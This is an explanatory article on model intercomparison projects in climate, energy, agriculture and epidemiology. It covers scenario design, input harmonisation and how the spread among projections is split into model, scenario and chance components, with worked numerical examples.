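# Model intercomparison projects: running many teams' models on the same scenarios

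## What a model intercomparison is and what it can check

In a model intercomparison, several teams run their own models on the same scenarios, under the same written rules, and compare the results. Energy economists have done this since the 1970s and climate scientists since the 1980s. Crop, macroeconomic and epidemic modelers also run intercomparisons. Most of the models are computer simulations of things nobody can experiment on, because there is only one atmosphere and one world economy, and the years being studied are usually in the future.

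### The choices behind a single result

Anyone who builds such a model has to decide which processes to include, which equations to use for them, what values to give poorly measured quantities, and which data to fit. There are dozens of these decisions, and a competent colleague could defend a different choice for most of them. Defensible choices that change the result are usually called modeler degrees of freedom. Someone who reads only one team's result can't tell whether another good team would have reached a similar one.

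The clearest evidence that this matters comes from statistics, where the task is much simpler than simulating a climate. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, even though 83% of participants had taught data analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping analytical choices, reports that the choices the organizers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in the results and that 95.2% stayed unexplained.

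AI analysts also reach different results from the same data. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts almost 5,000 times on three data sets, each with a fixed hypothesis. On one data set, even the analyses that passed an audit disagreed about the direction of the effect. Analysts told to search for support for the hypothesis found it 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set, than analysts told that the hypothesis was implausible.

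Many teams vary their own model's parameters to see how the results change. But as Tebaldi and Knutti (2007) point out in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, no range of parameter values turns one set of equations into another. To learn what a model with different equations would give, somebody has to build it and run it on the same problem.

### Four teams and a wheat field

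Suppose several teams model how the wheat yield on one field would change if the growing season were 2°C warmer, with rainfall and fertilizer unchanged. Those assumptions are the scenario, and every team uses them whether or not it thinks they are likely. The yield change each model produces is a projection, a result that holds if the scenario holds, whereas a forecast states what will happen without that condition. The organizers also write a protocol, the rules on inputs, outputs, formats and deadlines. If the protocol gives every team the same weather file and soil data, this is called harmonisation, and those inputs can no longer cause differences between the models' results.

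Suppose teams A and B run model X and get yield losses of 4% and 8%, while teams C and D run model Y and get 12% and 16%. The four results are the ensemble, a word modelers also use for a single projection that combines them, such as the average loss of 10%. The variation among the results is the spread, which modelers usually measure as a variance. Here the squared distances from the average are 36, 4, 4 and 36, so the variance is 20.

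Model Y contains an equation for heat damage during flowering and model X does not, which is a structural difference. Teams A and B used identical equations but ended up 4 points apart because they calibrated the model against different past harvests. This is a team effect, the part of the spread that comes from the people running a model. In this example, 16 of the 20 units of variance lie between the two models and 4 lie between teams using the same model. With only two teams per model, some of the 16 could also be team effect.

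If only team A had published, a farmer would have read "4%" and had no hint of the rest.

In many comparisons, only one team runs each model, so the spread in results mixes differences between the models with differences in how the teams set them up. Schivley, Barone and colleagues (2024) argue in *Process and Policy Insights from an Intercomparison of Open Electricity System Capacity Expansion Models* that much of what researchers in earlier energy studies attributed to differences between models came from differences in setup.

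### Four uses of a comparison

The most basic use of a model intercomparison is finding mistakes. Schivley's group gave the same data to four open-source models that search for the cheapest way to supply the United States with electricity, and looked for the cause whenever the results differed. In most cases it was an error in the input data, an unintended difference in set-up, or a subtle difference in how the models handled investment periods and plant retirements. For instance, some models needed a plant's cost as a lump sum and others as a yearly payment, and the teams had to check that the two matched. After the teams fixed these problems, the total costs of the four plans differed by 0.2–0.3%. A team working alone could easily have missed such errors, since a large model with a wrong input still produces a plausible-looking power system.

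In 1982, climate scientists began comparing the pieces of code that calculate how radiation passes through the air. The codes disagreed by 30 to 70 watts per square meter on infrared radiation under a clear sky, according to Durack, Taylor and colleagues in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*. By comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere changes the planet's energy balance by roughly 4 watts per square meter.

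A comparison can also measure how much models disagree, which is useful even when nobody knows which model is right. US government economists once used a model to estimate the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and they could have been suspected of choosing a model that gave low estimates. *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* (Huntington 2021) reports that a comparison put their model close to the average of ten.

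Explaining why models disagree is harder. The classic success is *Interpretation of cloud-climate feedback as produced by 14 atmospheric general circulation models*, which Robert Cess and colleagues published in 1989. They imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 14 atmospheric models, as a stand-in for climate change, and found that the models' sensitivity varied about threefold, mostly because they treated clouds differently. Modelers therefore knew where to work next.

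Such precise diagnoses are unusual. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, reviewed 280 papers that used results from one large climate comparison. Of these, 98 tried to interpret the models' behavior, but none looked in detail at the parameterizations, the simplified formulas that stand in for processes too small for a model to resolve. The researchers mostly looked for correlations among outputs. Running models under a common protocol is therefore not enough to explain their results. Researchers also need to know how the models work internally, or design a test that isolates one part of them, as Cess's group did.

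The fourth use is pooling, which means combining the models' answers into one. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, reasons that to the extent that the models' errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the average should be more accurate than the individual models. Seasonal weather forecasts support this. Tebaldi and Knutti note that for any one variable the average may be little better than the best single model, and that the gain is clearest across many variables at once. Pooling is the most demanding use of a comparison because it relies on the errors being independent, an assumption that hunting for bugs doesn't require.

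### Agreement does not show accuracy

Suppose that both wheat models leave out a pest that thrives in warm springs. All four teams will then be too optimistic, and adding a fifth team that also omits the pest will only make the result look more reliable. Climate models have the same problem. Tebaldi and Knutti point out that they have similar resolution, rely on the same theoretical arguments, are tuned to the same observations, and in some cases include whole components borrowed from another group. Most models of the time overestimated the sunlight reaching the ground and underestimated the infrared radiation there, and averaging their results would not remove these shared errors as it would random ones.

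Models can also agree on a total while disagreeing about its parts. *Cloud feedback in atmospheric general circulation models* (Cess, Zhang and colleagues, 1996) repeated the cloud comparison and found that the models agreed much more closely than before on the net effect of clouds, but still differed substantially on the components of that effect.

Harmonisation, or giving models the same inputs, itself brings their results closer together. The four electricity models came within 0.3% of one another after their users had given them the same fuel prices, equipment costs and demand. The scenarios left out demand growth from data centers. The close match is good evidence that the four programs solve the same problem correctly, but it is no evidence that the fuel prices are right, and Schivley and colleagues do not claim that it is.

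Organizers ask for results from anyone willing to contribute, and interest, funding and computer time determine who does. Tebaldi and Knutti discuss the resulting collection of models, which climate scientists call an ensemble of opportunity. It is neither a random nor a systematic sample of possible models. Around 2000, when the organizers of the main climate comparison asked for much fuller output than before, they received only 12 complete sets.

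No group sets out to build an extreme model. Each tunes its model until it fits the observations well enough, and rarely checks whether other parameter values would fit the past equally well but give a different future. The range across models can therefore be too narrow. For example, climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from about 2.0 to 4.5°C in the large models of 2007. Most studies that used observations with simpler models, or varied one model's parameters widely, found a substantial probability of more than 4.5°C and could not exclude 6°C or more. Tebaldi and Knutti concluded that the ensemble's range was probably a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, and guidance from an IPCC expert meeting (2010) warns that spread is "rarely a direct measure of uncertainty".

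A wide spread in results is therefore more informative than a narrow one. A wide spread that remains after the teams have corrected their mistakes shows that competent people can differ at least that much, while a narrow spread may only show that they all learned the subject from the same sources.

### Who started the comparisons, and for whom

Macroeconomists were among the early users of model comparisons. With funding from the National Science Foundation, the National Bureau of Economic Research organized seminars to compare forecasts of the US economy and the responses of the models behind them. An account appeared in 1973. Central banks and finance ministries, which run such models themselves, have the most direct use for these comparisons.

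Energy researchers took up model comparison after the oil embargo. The US government had built a very large model to explore how the country could do without foreign oil, and its staff soon learned that the goal was unrealistic. Models like this produced pages of numbers. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) reports that people who studied energy policy complained that preoccupation with this detail had weakened the models' influence on decisions. The Energy Modeling Forum began at Stanford University in 1976 as a remedy, and the paper's title became its motto.

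The Energy Modeling Forum convenes a working group for each topic. The group picks existing models, designs tests to show how they behave, and publishes a report on their strengths and weaknesses. According to the Forum's *About EMF*, a group has 50 to 100 members, half of them model builders and half model users, and the participating institutions include oil companies, utilities, universities and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The first study, on energy and the economy, used a simple curve to show that much of the difference between the models' estimates of the economic damage from scarce energy depended on how easily the economy could substitute other things for energy.

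The motto has held up reasonably well. According to Huntington, the early studies that gave a believable explanation of how things work did better than those that tried to predict energy markets. But governments sometimes need numbers. In 2010, a US interagency group used three integrated assessment models, which link the economy and energy use to the climate, to estimate the dollar value of the harm from emitting more carbon dioxide. The estimates have been controversial ever since.

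The decisive step in climate science was the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project of 1990. Every group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, and 31 groups, nearly the whole field, had taken part by 1995. Its successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), started after a workshop in 1994 and compares models that simulate the atmosphere and a moving ocean together. A working group of the World Climate Research Programme convenes CMIP, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California agreed to host the results.

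Durack and colleagues single out two changes that these projects brought. Modeling groups agreed to run the same experiments, and they agreed to let outsiders examine output that had seldom left the group that produced it. Starting with its third phase, CMIP included scenarios of future emissions and opened its data to any researcher. The IPCC became the most visible user of CMIP results. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues count four of the seven figures in the summary for policymakers of its 2007 report as drawing on them. The two bodies are separate, and CMIP's organizers have tried to weaken the link between them because the IPCC's deadlines put heavy pressure on modelers. CMIP is now in its seventh phase, and the *Geoscientific Model Development* special issue *CMIP7 scientific objectives, experimental design, and organization* was still adding protocols in October 2026.

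Crop modelers founded the Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project (AgMIP) in 2010. In *The Agricultural Model Intercomparison and Improvement Project*, Rosenzweig, Jones and colleagues describe its purpose as working out how climate change affects the world's food security. The project's community now includes policymakers and farming practitioners as well as scientists (AgMIP, 2025).

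The epidemic hubs were set up fastest. In April 2020 a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams in one format, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the combined forecast. Each team predicted what it expected to happen, without a shared scenario. A separate hub started at the end of that year to collect projections under common assumptions about matters such as vaccination. Modelers in both hubs could see the outcomes within weeks or months, which climate modelers cannot.

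## Setting the shared scenarios and rules

The organizers of a comparison make their most important decisions before any team runs a model. They choose a question, write scenarios that address it, and decide which inputs every team must share. Then they list the outputs they want and set a file format, a deadline, and a rule on whether teams may replace their results later. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to correct, because by the time anyone notices them the teams have usually used up their computer time.

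### The question

Huntington recommends that the people who will use the results help choose the question, since they know which trade-offs are in dispute. It is also better if the person in charge doesn't own one of the competing models, because other teams are more likely to join if they expect equal treatment.

The organizers of CMIP7, the current phase of the main climate comparison, chose questions on which a new set of runs could make progress. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) lists four of them: the pattern of ocean warming, dangerous weather, the response of water and carbon to human management, and tipping points. The organizers included ocean warming because observed temperature trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of the range that the previous generation of models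 simulated, or outside it. They left out cloud processes because models with a much finer grid may be better suited to studying them.

### Three ways to design scenarios

Studies at the Energy Modeling Forum often start with a reference case, a future without the policy under study, and compare other cases with it. One of those cases can be the policy itself, but Huntington warns that governments keep changing a rule's details while they write it. A study that makes one proposal look bad may also lead its supporters to distrust the models. For these reasons, a Forum study published in 2015 used a generic performance standard for power plants while the Obama administration was preparing its Clean Power Plan. The standard didn't match the final rule, but Huntington thinks it still helped policymakers.

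A carbon tax that starts at a stated level and rises at a stated rate can be a useful scenario even if no government is likely to adopt it, because under certain assumptions it is the cheapest way to cut emissions. The protocol has to specify how the government uses the revenue, for instance by returning it in fixed payments. Otherwise some teams will assume the revenue pays for tax cuts and others won't, and nobody will be able to tell how much of the difference in costs comes from that assumption.

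Diagnostic cases are designed to isolate one response in each model, not to represent a policy. A 2013 Forum study of natural gas estimated the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which producers increase output when the price rises by 1%. This number may not be an input in a large model, because it results from many equations together. The organizers compared the reference case with a case of faster economic growth, keeping gas resources, extraction costs and technology the same. Faster growth raises demand, so price and output move along an unchanged supply curve. If the price rose by 10% and output by 6%, the elasticity would be 0.6.

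To measure the elasticity of demand, the study instead made gas scarcer and more expensive to extract, while keeping economic growth and other fuel prices the same. If the price then rose by 20% and consumption fell by 8%, the elasticity would be −0.4. Two teams that disagree about the future price of gas can compare their supply and demand elasticities to see whether their models differ in how producers respond, how consumers respond, or neither. The 1989 cloud experiment, which imposed a change in sea temperature, was also a diagnostic run in this sense.

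The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collects epidemic projections made under shared assumptions, has often used a two-by-two design. In September 2021, nobody knew whether the United States would vaccinate children aged 5 to 11 that autumn, or whether a variant more contagious than Delta would appear. The hub's organizers combined the two possible answers to each question into four scenarios, and every team projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths in all four.

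An example with invented numbers shows why the organizers wanted all four combinations. Suppose a model projects 100,000 hospitalizations with neither child vaccination nor a new variant, 80,000 with vaccination alone, 200,000 with the variant alone and 150,000 with both. Vaccination then prevents 20,000 hospitalizations without the variant and 50,000 with it. If the organizers had changed only one factor at a time, they would have had only the first three numbers, and adding up the separate effects would have given 180,000 for the fourth, which is 30,000 too many. The design also helps officials decide about vaccines, because they can see what vaccination would achieve whether or not the variant appears.

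The drawback is that the number of scenarios doubles with each added factor. Three factors need eight scenarios and four need sixteen, so the organizers have to pick the two factors that matter most and hope that nothing else changes much. But Omicron, which appeared in November 2021, differed from Delta in more than contagiousness.

To take part in CMIP7, a modeling group must complete a set of baseline experiments called the DECK; the other experiments are optional. The DECK includes a long control run under 1850 conditions, a simulation of 1850 to 2021, a run of the atmosphere alone over observed sea temperatures, and three short runs that measure how strongly a given change in the atmosphere disturbs the model's energy balance. In two more runs, carbon dioxide either quadruples at once or rises by 1% a year. Modelers use the unrealistic quadrupling run to estimate climate sensitivity.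 At the lengths in the protocol, the DECK adds up to about 1,150 simulated years, whereas a single scenario running to 2100 takes 79.

The optional part is the Assessment Fast Track, a short list of experiments meant to serve the next IPCC report and the people who plan for climate change. It responds to the previous phase, CMIP6, for which the organizers endorsed 22 separate comparisons. Dunne and colleagues report that modeling centers came to see these as one monolithic request and hurried to finish everything in time for the IPCC. Now each center may choose from the list. This is easier for small centers, but if different groups of models run different experiments, the averages for two scenarios may differ partly because they include different models. The organizers advise running the highest and lowest scenarios first, which reduces this problem because centers that run out of time will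 at least have covered the same extremes.

The Forum's design is the best of the three for explaining why models disagree, and it is practical because most energy models run quickly. The Hub's design produces a quick answer to a narrow question. CMIP7 serves many users at once, and because groups have repeated most of its baseline runs in every recent phase, researchers can compare generations of models on the same scenarios.

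### Fixing an input, and what it costs

Harmonising an input removes differences that would interfere with the comparison. It also hides any disagreement among the teams about that input, and sometimes that disagreement is what a reader most needs to know about.

Suppose two teams use energy models to estimate the cost of holding a country's emissions to 50 million tons a year. Without any policy, team A expects emissions of 80 million tons and team B expects 120 million, because B expects faster economic growth. Team A therefore has to cut 30 million tons and team B 70 million. If both models put the cost at $20 a ton, A reports $600 million and B reports $1.4 billion, although they agree about how expensive it is to cut emissions. If the organizers give both teams a baseline of 100 million tons, both report $1 billion. The shared baseline is the right design for testing whether the models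 describe the same technology. But a finance minister who sees only the $1 billion will not learn that the bill could be 40% lower or higher, depending on which team is right about growth.

Huntington compares a standard baseline to a physics experiment at controlled temperature and pressure. The experiment isolates a relationship, but doesn't show how uncertain the outcome is when temperature and pressure can vary too. For this reason, many comparisons of climate policy let each team keep its own baseline, but it is then hard to explain why the cost estimates differ. Huntington says the choice depends on what the policymakers need to know.

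When the models take little compute to run, there is little reason to choose between baselines, because each team can run the policy once with its own and once with the standard one. In the example, the results differ by $800 million when the teams use their own baselines and not at all when they use the standard one, so the whole gap comes from the baselines.

CMIP7 does something similar with carbon dioxide. In earlier phases, every model used the same atmospheric carbon dioxide concentrations for each scenario. But the concentration depends on how much forests, soils and oceans absorb, and estimates of this differ between models, especially in a warmer climate. Fixing the concentration hid these differences, which made the range of projected warming too narrow. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) ask groups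 to start from emissions where they can and let their models calculate the concentration.

Starting from emissions will produce visible errors. When CMIP6 groups simulated the past this way, their carbon dioxide levels for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. Van Vuuren and colleagues ask groups to report such errors rather than correct them artificially. Groups that start from emissions should also run the Medium scenario with prescribed concentrations, so that researchers can see how much the carbon cycle adds to the range of results. Some models can't calculate concentrations and will still receive them as an input. Their results will probably span a narrower range, and anyone who pools the two kinds of runs will have to allow for that difference.

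Other inputs stay fixed, including methane concentrations, the solar cycle and a steady background of volcanic dust. Harmonising these loses little, because no climate group has special knowledge of future eruptions and separate guesses would only add noise. A reasonable rule is to fix inputs that lie outside both the question and the teams' expertise, and to leave open whatever the comparison is about. How an input is treated therefore depends on the field. Climate modelers can take future coal use as given, but it may be the main result for an energy modeler.

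The scenarios also assume, though everyone knows it is false, that climate change does no damage to farming, economic growth or anything else. They leave damage out because other researchers will later estimate it from the climate results and would otherwise count it twice. The integrated assessment models that produce each scenario's emissions also cover only some kinds of damage. These are good reasons, but the assumption makes the High scenario somewhat odd, because its economy carries on unharmed through more than 3°C of warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they judge the scenario plausible only if climate change does no such harm.

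### Outputs and file formats

If a team doesn't save an output, nobody can analyze it later without rerunning the model, but every additional output takes storage and staff time. CMIP7's organizers began with 132 widely used variables. Then 106 authors from 25 countries helped merge requests from different research fields into one list, which was released in three versions between November 2024 and April 2025.

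Organizers who want to explain disagreements need intermediate results as well as final ones. In a wheat comparison, they can't tell from yield alone whether two models differ in the date of flowering or in the damage that heat does on that date. Organizers also need a measure of each team's uncertainty. The epidemic hubs ask for quantiles, such as the number that a team thinks deaths have a 90% chance of not exceeding. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage at least five runs per scenario with different starting conditions, because the weather in any single run is partly due to chance.

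Many false disagreements between models start with the file format. One team may report emissions from fossil fuels alone while another includes deforestation, or one may give a yearly total where another gives a monthly average. A good protocol specifies names, units, time steps and definitions, and a program can check most of these when a file arrives. CMIP7 also requires a standard description of every model, after users complained that they had to piece the information together from articles, websites and databases.

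### Deadlines, and scenarios overtaken by events

A short deadline shuts out teams with large models or few staff, but a long one lets the scenarios become outdated. In CMIP6, five years passed between the first emissions data in 2015 and the last climate runs in 2020, so the first years the scenarios covered were over before the results came out. Studies of climate impacts, which need the climate results as input, started even later. For CMIP7, the organizers matched emissions to the historical record up to 2023 and asked the integrated assessment teams to stay close to current trends until 2025. Even so, the emissions data came out in September 2026, more than three years after the planning meeting in June 2023. Governments have meanwhile been arguing about when the next IPCC reports should appear, and Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on CMIP7 describes the difficulty of working toward a moving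 deadline.

The new scenarios show how far the old ones had diverged from what actually happened. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran both sets through the same simple climate model, so the differences in warming below come from emissions alone.

| Scenario | Net CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tons) | Median warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Old highest (SSP5-8.5) | about 7,600 | 4.7 |
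| New High | 3,820 | 3.3 |
| New Medium | 2,814 | 2.9 |
| New Very Low | 310 | 1.6 |
| Old lowest (SSP1-1.9) | about 110 | 1.5 |

The high end fell because the old highest scenario relied on an enormous expansion of coal. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call that scenario's emissions implausible, given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emission trends. The old set also included worlds without any climate policy, whereas in the new Medium scenario policies stay as they were in 2025, and in the High scenario governments roll them back.

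Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C drop from the old highest scenario to the path of current policies. The rest is there because the old scenario was a worst case and never a likely outcome, although many readers thought it was.

At the low end, the old SSP1-1.9 scenario had emissions falling quickly from 2020, but they didn't. In the new Very Low scenario, warming therefore passes 1.5°C, peaks at around 1.8°C in the middle of the century and then falls as people remove carbon dioxide from the air.

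The 3.3°C figure for the High scenario is a median, and Hausfather's 5–95% range runs from 2.6 to 4.4°C. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* reports that warming in this scenario continues after 2100 and, in about 2150, reaches the level once projected for 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgment and accept that the real future may fall outside the seven scenarios. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so an average across them would be meaningless.

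Teams tried out the new scenarios in several integrated assessment models, and the organizers picked one version of each scenario to pass on to the climate modelers. The seven chosen versions come from seven different models, which complicates comparisons between scenarios. The difference between High and Medium, for example, is partly due to different policies and partly due to different models of the economy.

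### Whether teams may resubmit

Banning resubmission is a bad idea, because teams in the four-model electricity comparison found most of their errors only after seeing one another's results. But a team that may change anything at any time can also adjust its results toward the others' without having found an error. A workable compromise is to collect sealed first submissions, allow later corrections if the team explains in writing what was wrong, and keep both versions.

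CMIP7's protocol has numbered versions because its details will change while groups are still running their models. Each team should record in its results files which version it followed. Otherwise, analysts could later mistake a change in the rules for a difference between models.

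## Splitting the spread between scenarios, models and chance

The organizers collect a projection from each model under each scenario. These projections differ because the scenarios differ and because the models respond differently to the same scenario. In climate models, chance also contributes to the differences, because two runs of the same model under the same scenario differ if they start from slightly different conditions.

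Better science can bring the models closer together, but it can't settle how much coal the world will burn in 2070 or remove chance from predictions more than a decade or so ahead. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, split the spread into its sources to show how much of it research might reduce.

### The method step by step

The method uses variances, because the variances of independent sources add up. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, write it as

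T(t, l) = M(t, l) + I(t, l) + S(t, l)

T is the total variance of the projections for time t and place l. M is the part due to the models, I is the part due to internal variability (the climate's natural fluctuations, or chance), and S is the part due to the scenarios. Dividing M, I or S by T gives its share of the variance.

Hawkins and Sutton had one temperature series from each of 15 models under each of three emissions scenarios, 45 in all. Their procedure was:

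1. Fit a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each series from 1950 to 2099. Take the curve as the model's response to emissions and the wiggles around it as chance.
2. For I, calculate the variance of the wiggles in each model and average it over the models. This gives one number for the whole century.
3. For M, calculate the variance among the models' curves in a given year under one scenario. Repeat for the other scenarios and average the results.
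4. For S, average the models' curves under each scenario, then calculate the variance of those averages.
5. Add the three terms to get T, and divide each by T.

They also gave more weight to models that had reproduced recent warming well, which made little difference.

By 2020, Lehner and colleagues could separate chance from the response to emissions without the curve, because modeling centers had run seven of their models between 16 and 100 times each, changing only the starting conditions. They took the average of a model's runs as its response to emissions, and the variance among its runs as chance. M is then the variance of the seven averages, and I is the average of the seven variances. They still had to take S from CMIP5, the fifth phase of the main climate comparison, because few centers had made so many runs under more than one scenario.

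### A small example

Suppose three models project the following warming, in °C. Each number is the average of so many runs that chance no longer affects it.

| | Low scenario | High scenario | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Model C | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| Scenario's average | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The six projections have a variance of 1.417. The two scenario averages, 2.0 and 4.0, have a variance of 1.0, which is 71% of the total. The three model averages have a variance of 0.375, or 26%.

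That leaves 0.042, or 3%, which belongs to neither source alone. Model A is 0.75°C below the overall average, so if the two effects simply added up, it would give 1.25°C under the low scenario and 3.25°C under the high one. It actually gives 1.5 and 3.0, because it is less sensitive to emissions than the others, so its gap below the average widens as emissions rise. Statisticians call this an interaction. *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions* (Yip, Ferro and colleagues, 2011) added a separate term for it, using a standard technique, analysis of variance. In the paper's global temperature data, the interaction grew to about 5% of the total within two decades. One American model, for example, was relatively cool under low emissions and relatively warm under high ones.

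Hawkins and Sutton assumed that there was no interaction, but their method includes any interaction in the models' share, which is 29% in the example. The variance among the models is 0.167 under the low scenario and 0.667 under the high one. The average is 0.417, which is the sum of 0.375 for the models and 0.042 for the interaction. Yip and colleagues show algebraically that this average always equals the model and interaction terms added together.

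The three terms can also add up to more than the real variance. Most of the large ensembles covered only a high-emissions scenario, so Lehner and colleagues calculated M for the CMIP models from the highest scenario too, to keep the comparison fair. In the example, this makes M 0.667 and the sum 1.667, although the variance of the projections is only 1.417. The model share rises to 40%. The example exaggerates the problem. Lehner and colleagues note that models usually spread only slightly less under weaker scenarios, and that including interaction terms leads to similar conclusions.

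To include chance, suppose that each of the six numbers is the average of two runs, one 0.2°C higher and one 0.2°C lower. This adds 0.04 to the variance, or about 3% of the new total. But two runs are a poor sample of all the weather a model could produce. Yip and colleagues, who had only two runs per combination, point out that a variance calculated this way is on average half the true one.

### Which source matters when

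For ten-year averages of global temperature, chance matters most at first. Differences between models then account for most of the variance until about 2050. After that the scenario matters most, because changes in emissions take decades to show up in the temperature. Chance accounts for a smaller share of the variance over time because the other two sources grow, although its contribution in degrees doesn't shrink.

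Chance matters for longer in small regions and for rainfall. Hawkins and Sutton found that it made up 40–60% of the variance in most regions for the coming decade. Four decades ahead, differences between models accounted for more than 70% at high latitudes, probably because the models represent feedbacks such as melting ice differently. Lehner and colleagues found that chance still accounts for over 70% of the variance in winter precipitation near Seattle at the end of the century. A water manager there would gain little from waiting for a better climate model, and should plan for a wide range of winters.

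These shares also change between generations of models. Lehner and colleagues used the same method to calculate them for CMIP5 and its successor, CMIP6, for local temperature at every point on the globe. The global averages are below, with the share due to chance calculated by subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Decade | Generation | Chance | Models | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | CMIP5 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
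| | CMIP6 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP5 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| | CMIP6 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP5 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| | CMIP6 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

In CMIP5, emissions mattered most for projected temperatures around 2050, but in CMIP6 the choice of model mattered most. Part of the change reflects real disagreement between models, since CMIP6 included several that warm much more than any in CMIP5. Part of it is due to when the scenarios start to diverge. The CMIP5 scenarios diverge after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so in any given year the CMIP5 scenarios have had nine more years to move apart.

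One remedy is to compare models at the same level of global warming instead of in the same year. When Lehner and colleagues did this for global precipitation, the extra spread in CMIP6 disappeared. The newer models had produced a wider range of precipitation for a given year because they had warmed by different amounts by then. For temperature over the British Isles, a little of the extra spread remained.

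CMIP7 will change the shares again, because its scenarios span a narrower range. If only the highest and lowest scenarios in each set are used, Hausfather's median warming for 2100 gives a variance of 2.56 for the old pair (4.7 and 1.5°C) and 0.72 for the new pair (3.3 and 1.6°C). If the variance among models were 0.3 in both cases, roughly what Hausfather's range for the new High scenario implies, the scenario share would fall from about 90% to 71% without any change in the climate models. Neither share is the correct one, because the scenarios have no probabilities.

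Even the choice of runs affects each source's share of the spread. Some models in Yip's data had more than two runs per scenario, which left 97,200 ways to pick two for each combination of model and scenario. Northrop, a critic, showed the effect by analyzing all of them. In *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions'"*, Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2013) accepted the point. They repeated their analysis on six of these selections, and the main conclusions held, including the dominance of the scenario after 2050. The order of the sources is therefore more robust than their exact percentages.

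### Chance that looks like disagreement

A curve fitted to a single run can include a slow natural fluctuation as part of the response to emissions. Two runs of the same model then appear to respond differently, and variance due to chance is counted as variance between models.

Lehner and colleagues measured the size of this error by taking many runs of one model, treating each run as if it came from a different model, and applying the original method. The true model variance was zero, so any model variance the method produced was error. For global temperature, the error peaked around 2020 at about 10% of the total variance, or between 8% and 20% depending on which model they used, and fell below 5% by 2040. They put the error at under 20% for global averages generally, although it reached about 25% for global precipitation in the 2020s. For temperature over the British Isles, the peak ranged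 from 10% to 50%.

Using many models helps because the errors in their curves partly cancel, but this isn't enough at small scales. For local precipitation four decades ahead, differences between models account for 59% of the variance by the curve method but 34% by the large ensembles. A funder who relied on the first figure would overestimate how far better models could narrow the spread.

Repeated runs also have a limit, because the size of natural fluctuations differs between models. At the start of the century, the share of the spread in global temperature attributed to chance varies by almost 50 percentage points, depending on which model's fluctuations the analyst uses.

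### Targets and models in climate policy

Integrated assessment models have no weather to vary from run to run. Their results depend on the climate target, on the model, and on other assumptions such as population growth or the cost of hydrogen. To split the spread, some energy researchers use a method named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For the model, the Sobol index is

S(model) = Var(E[v | model]) / Var(v)

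Here v is a result, such as solar power in 2050, and E[v | model] is the average of v over all the scenarios that one model produced. The index is the variance of the models' averages divided by the total variance. In the small example it is 0.375/1.417, the same 26% as before. The Sobol method and the analysis of variance give the same result on a complete grid, where every model has run every scenario equally often.

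The database of climate policy scenarios behind the IPCC's sixth assessment report is far from a complete grid of models and scenarios. Two models produced 49% of its entries, and *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* (2025) reports that the most common model considerably influenced several of the assessment's key findings. The researchers who applied Sobol's method to about 1,200 of these scenarios corrected for this imbalance. They sorted the scenarios by model and level of warming, drew 3,000 at random with replacement from each combination, and calculated the indices from the resulting balanced set. They repeated the drawing 100 times and averaged the results. The drawback is that a combination with a single scenario counts as much as one with 84.

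The interaction between target and model accounted for an average of 16% of the variance in 2050, which was too much to ignore, so the researchers split it equally between the two. They attributed the remaining variance, which came from differences between runs of the same model at the same level of warming, to other assumptions.

Fossil fuel use depends mostly on the climate target. Nearly every scenario that keeps warming below 2°C phases out coal plants that lack carbon capture, whichever model produced it. The total amount of renewable electricity also depends mostly on the target until about 2050. But the amounts of solar, hydro and nuclear power in 2050 depend mostly on the model, as does the use of biofuels in transport. One model's median for biofuels was 4 to 40 times as high as the others'. The models make different assumptions about costs, how much of each source is available,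 and how the sources compete.

A government can therefore conclude from these scenarios that a strict target means very little coal. It shouldn't rely on a single model's figure for solar power, because another good model with the same target could easily give a very different one.

### When some runs are missing

Suppose model C in the small example never ran the low scenario. The high scenario now has a higher average partly because it is the only one that includes the warmest model, and it isn't obvious how much of the difference comes from the scenario and how much from model C.

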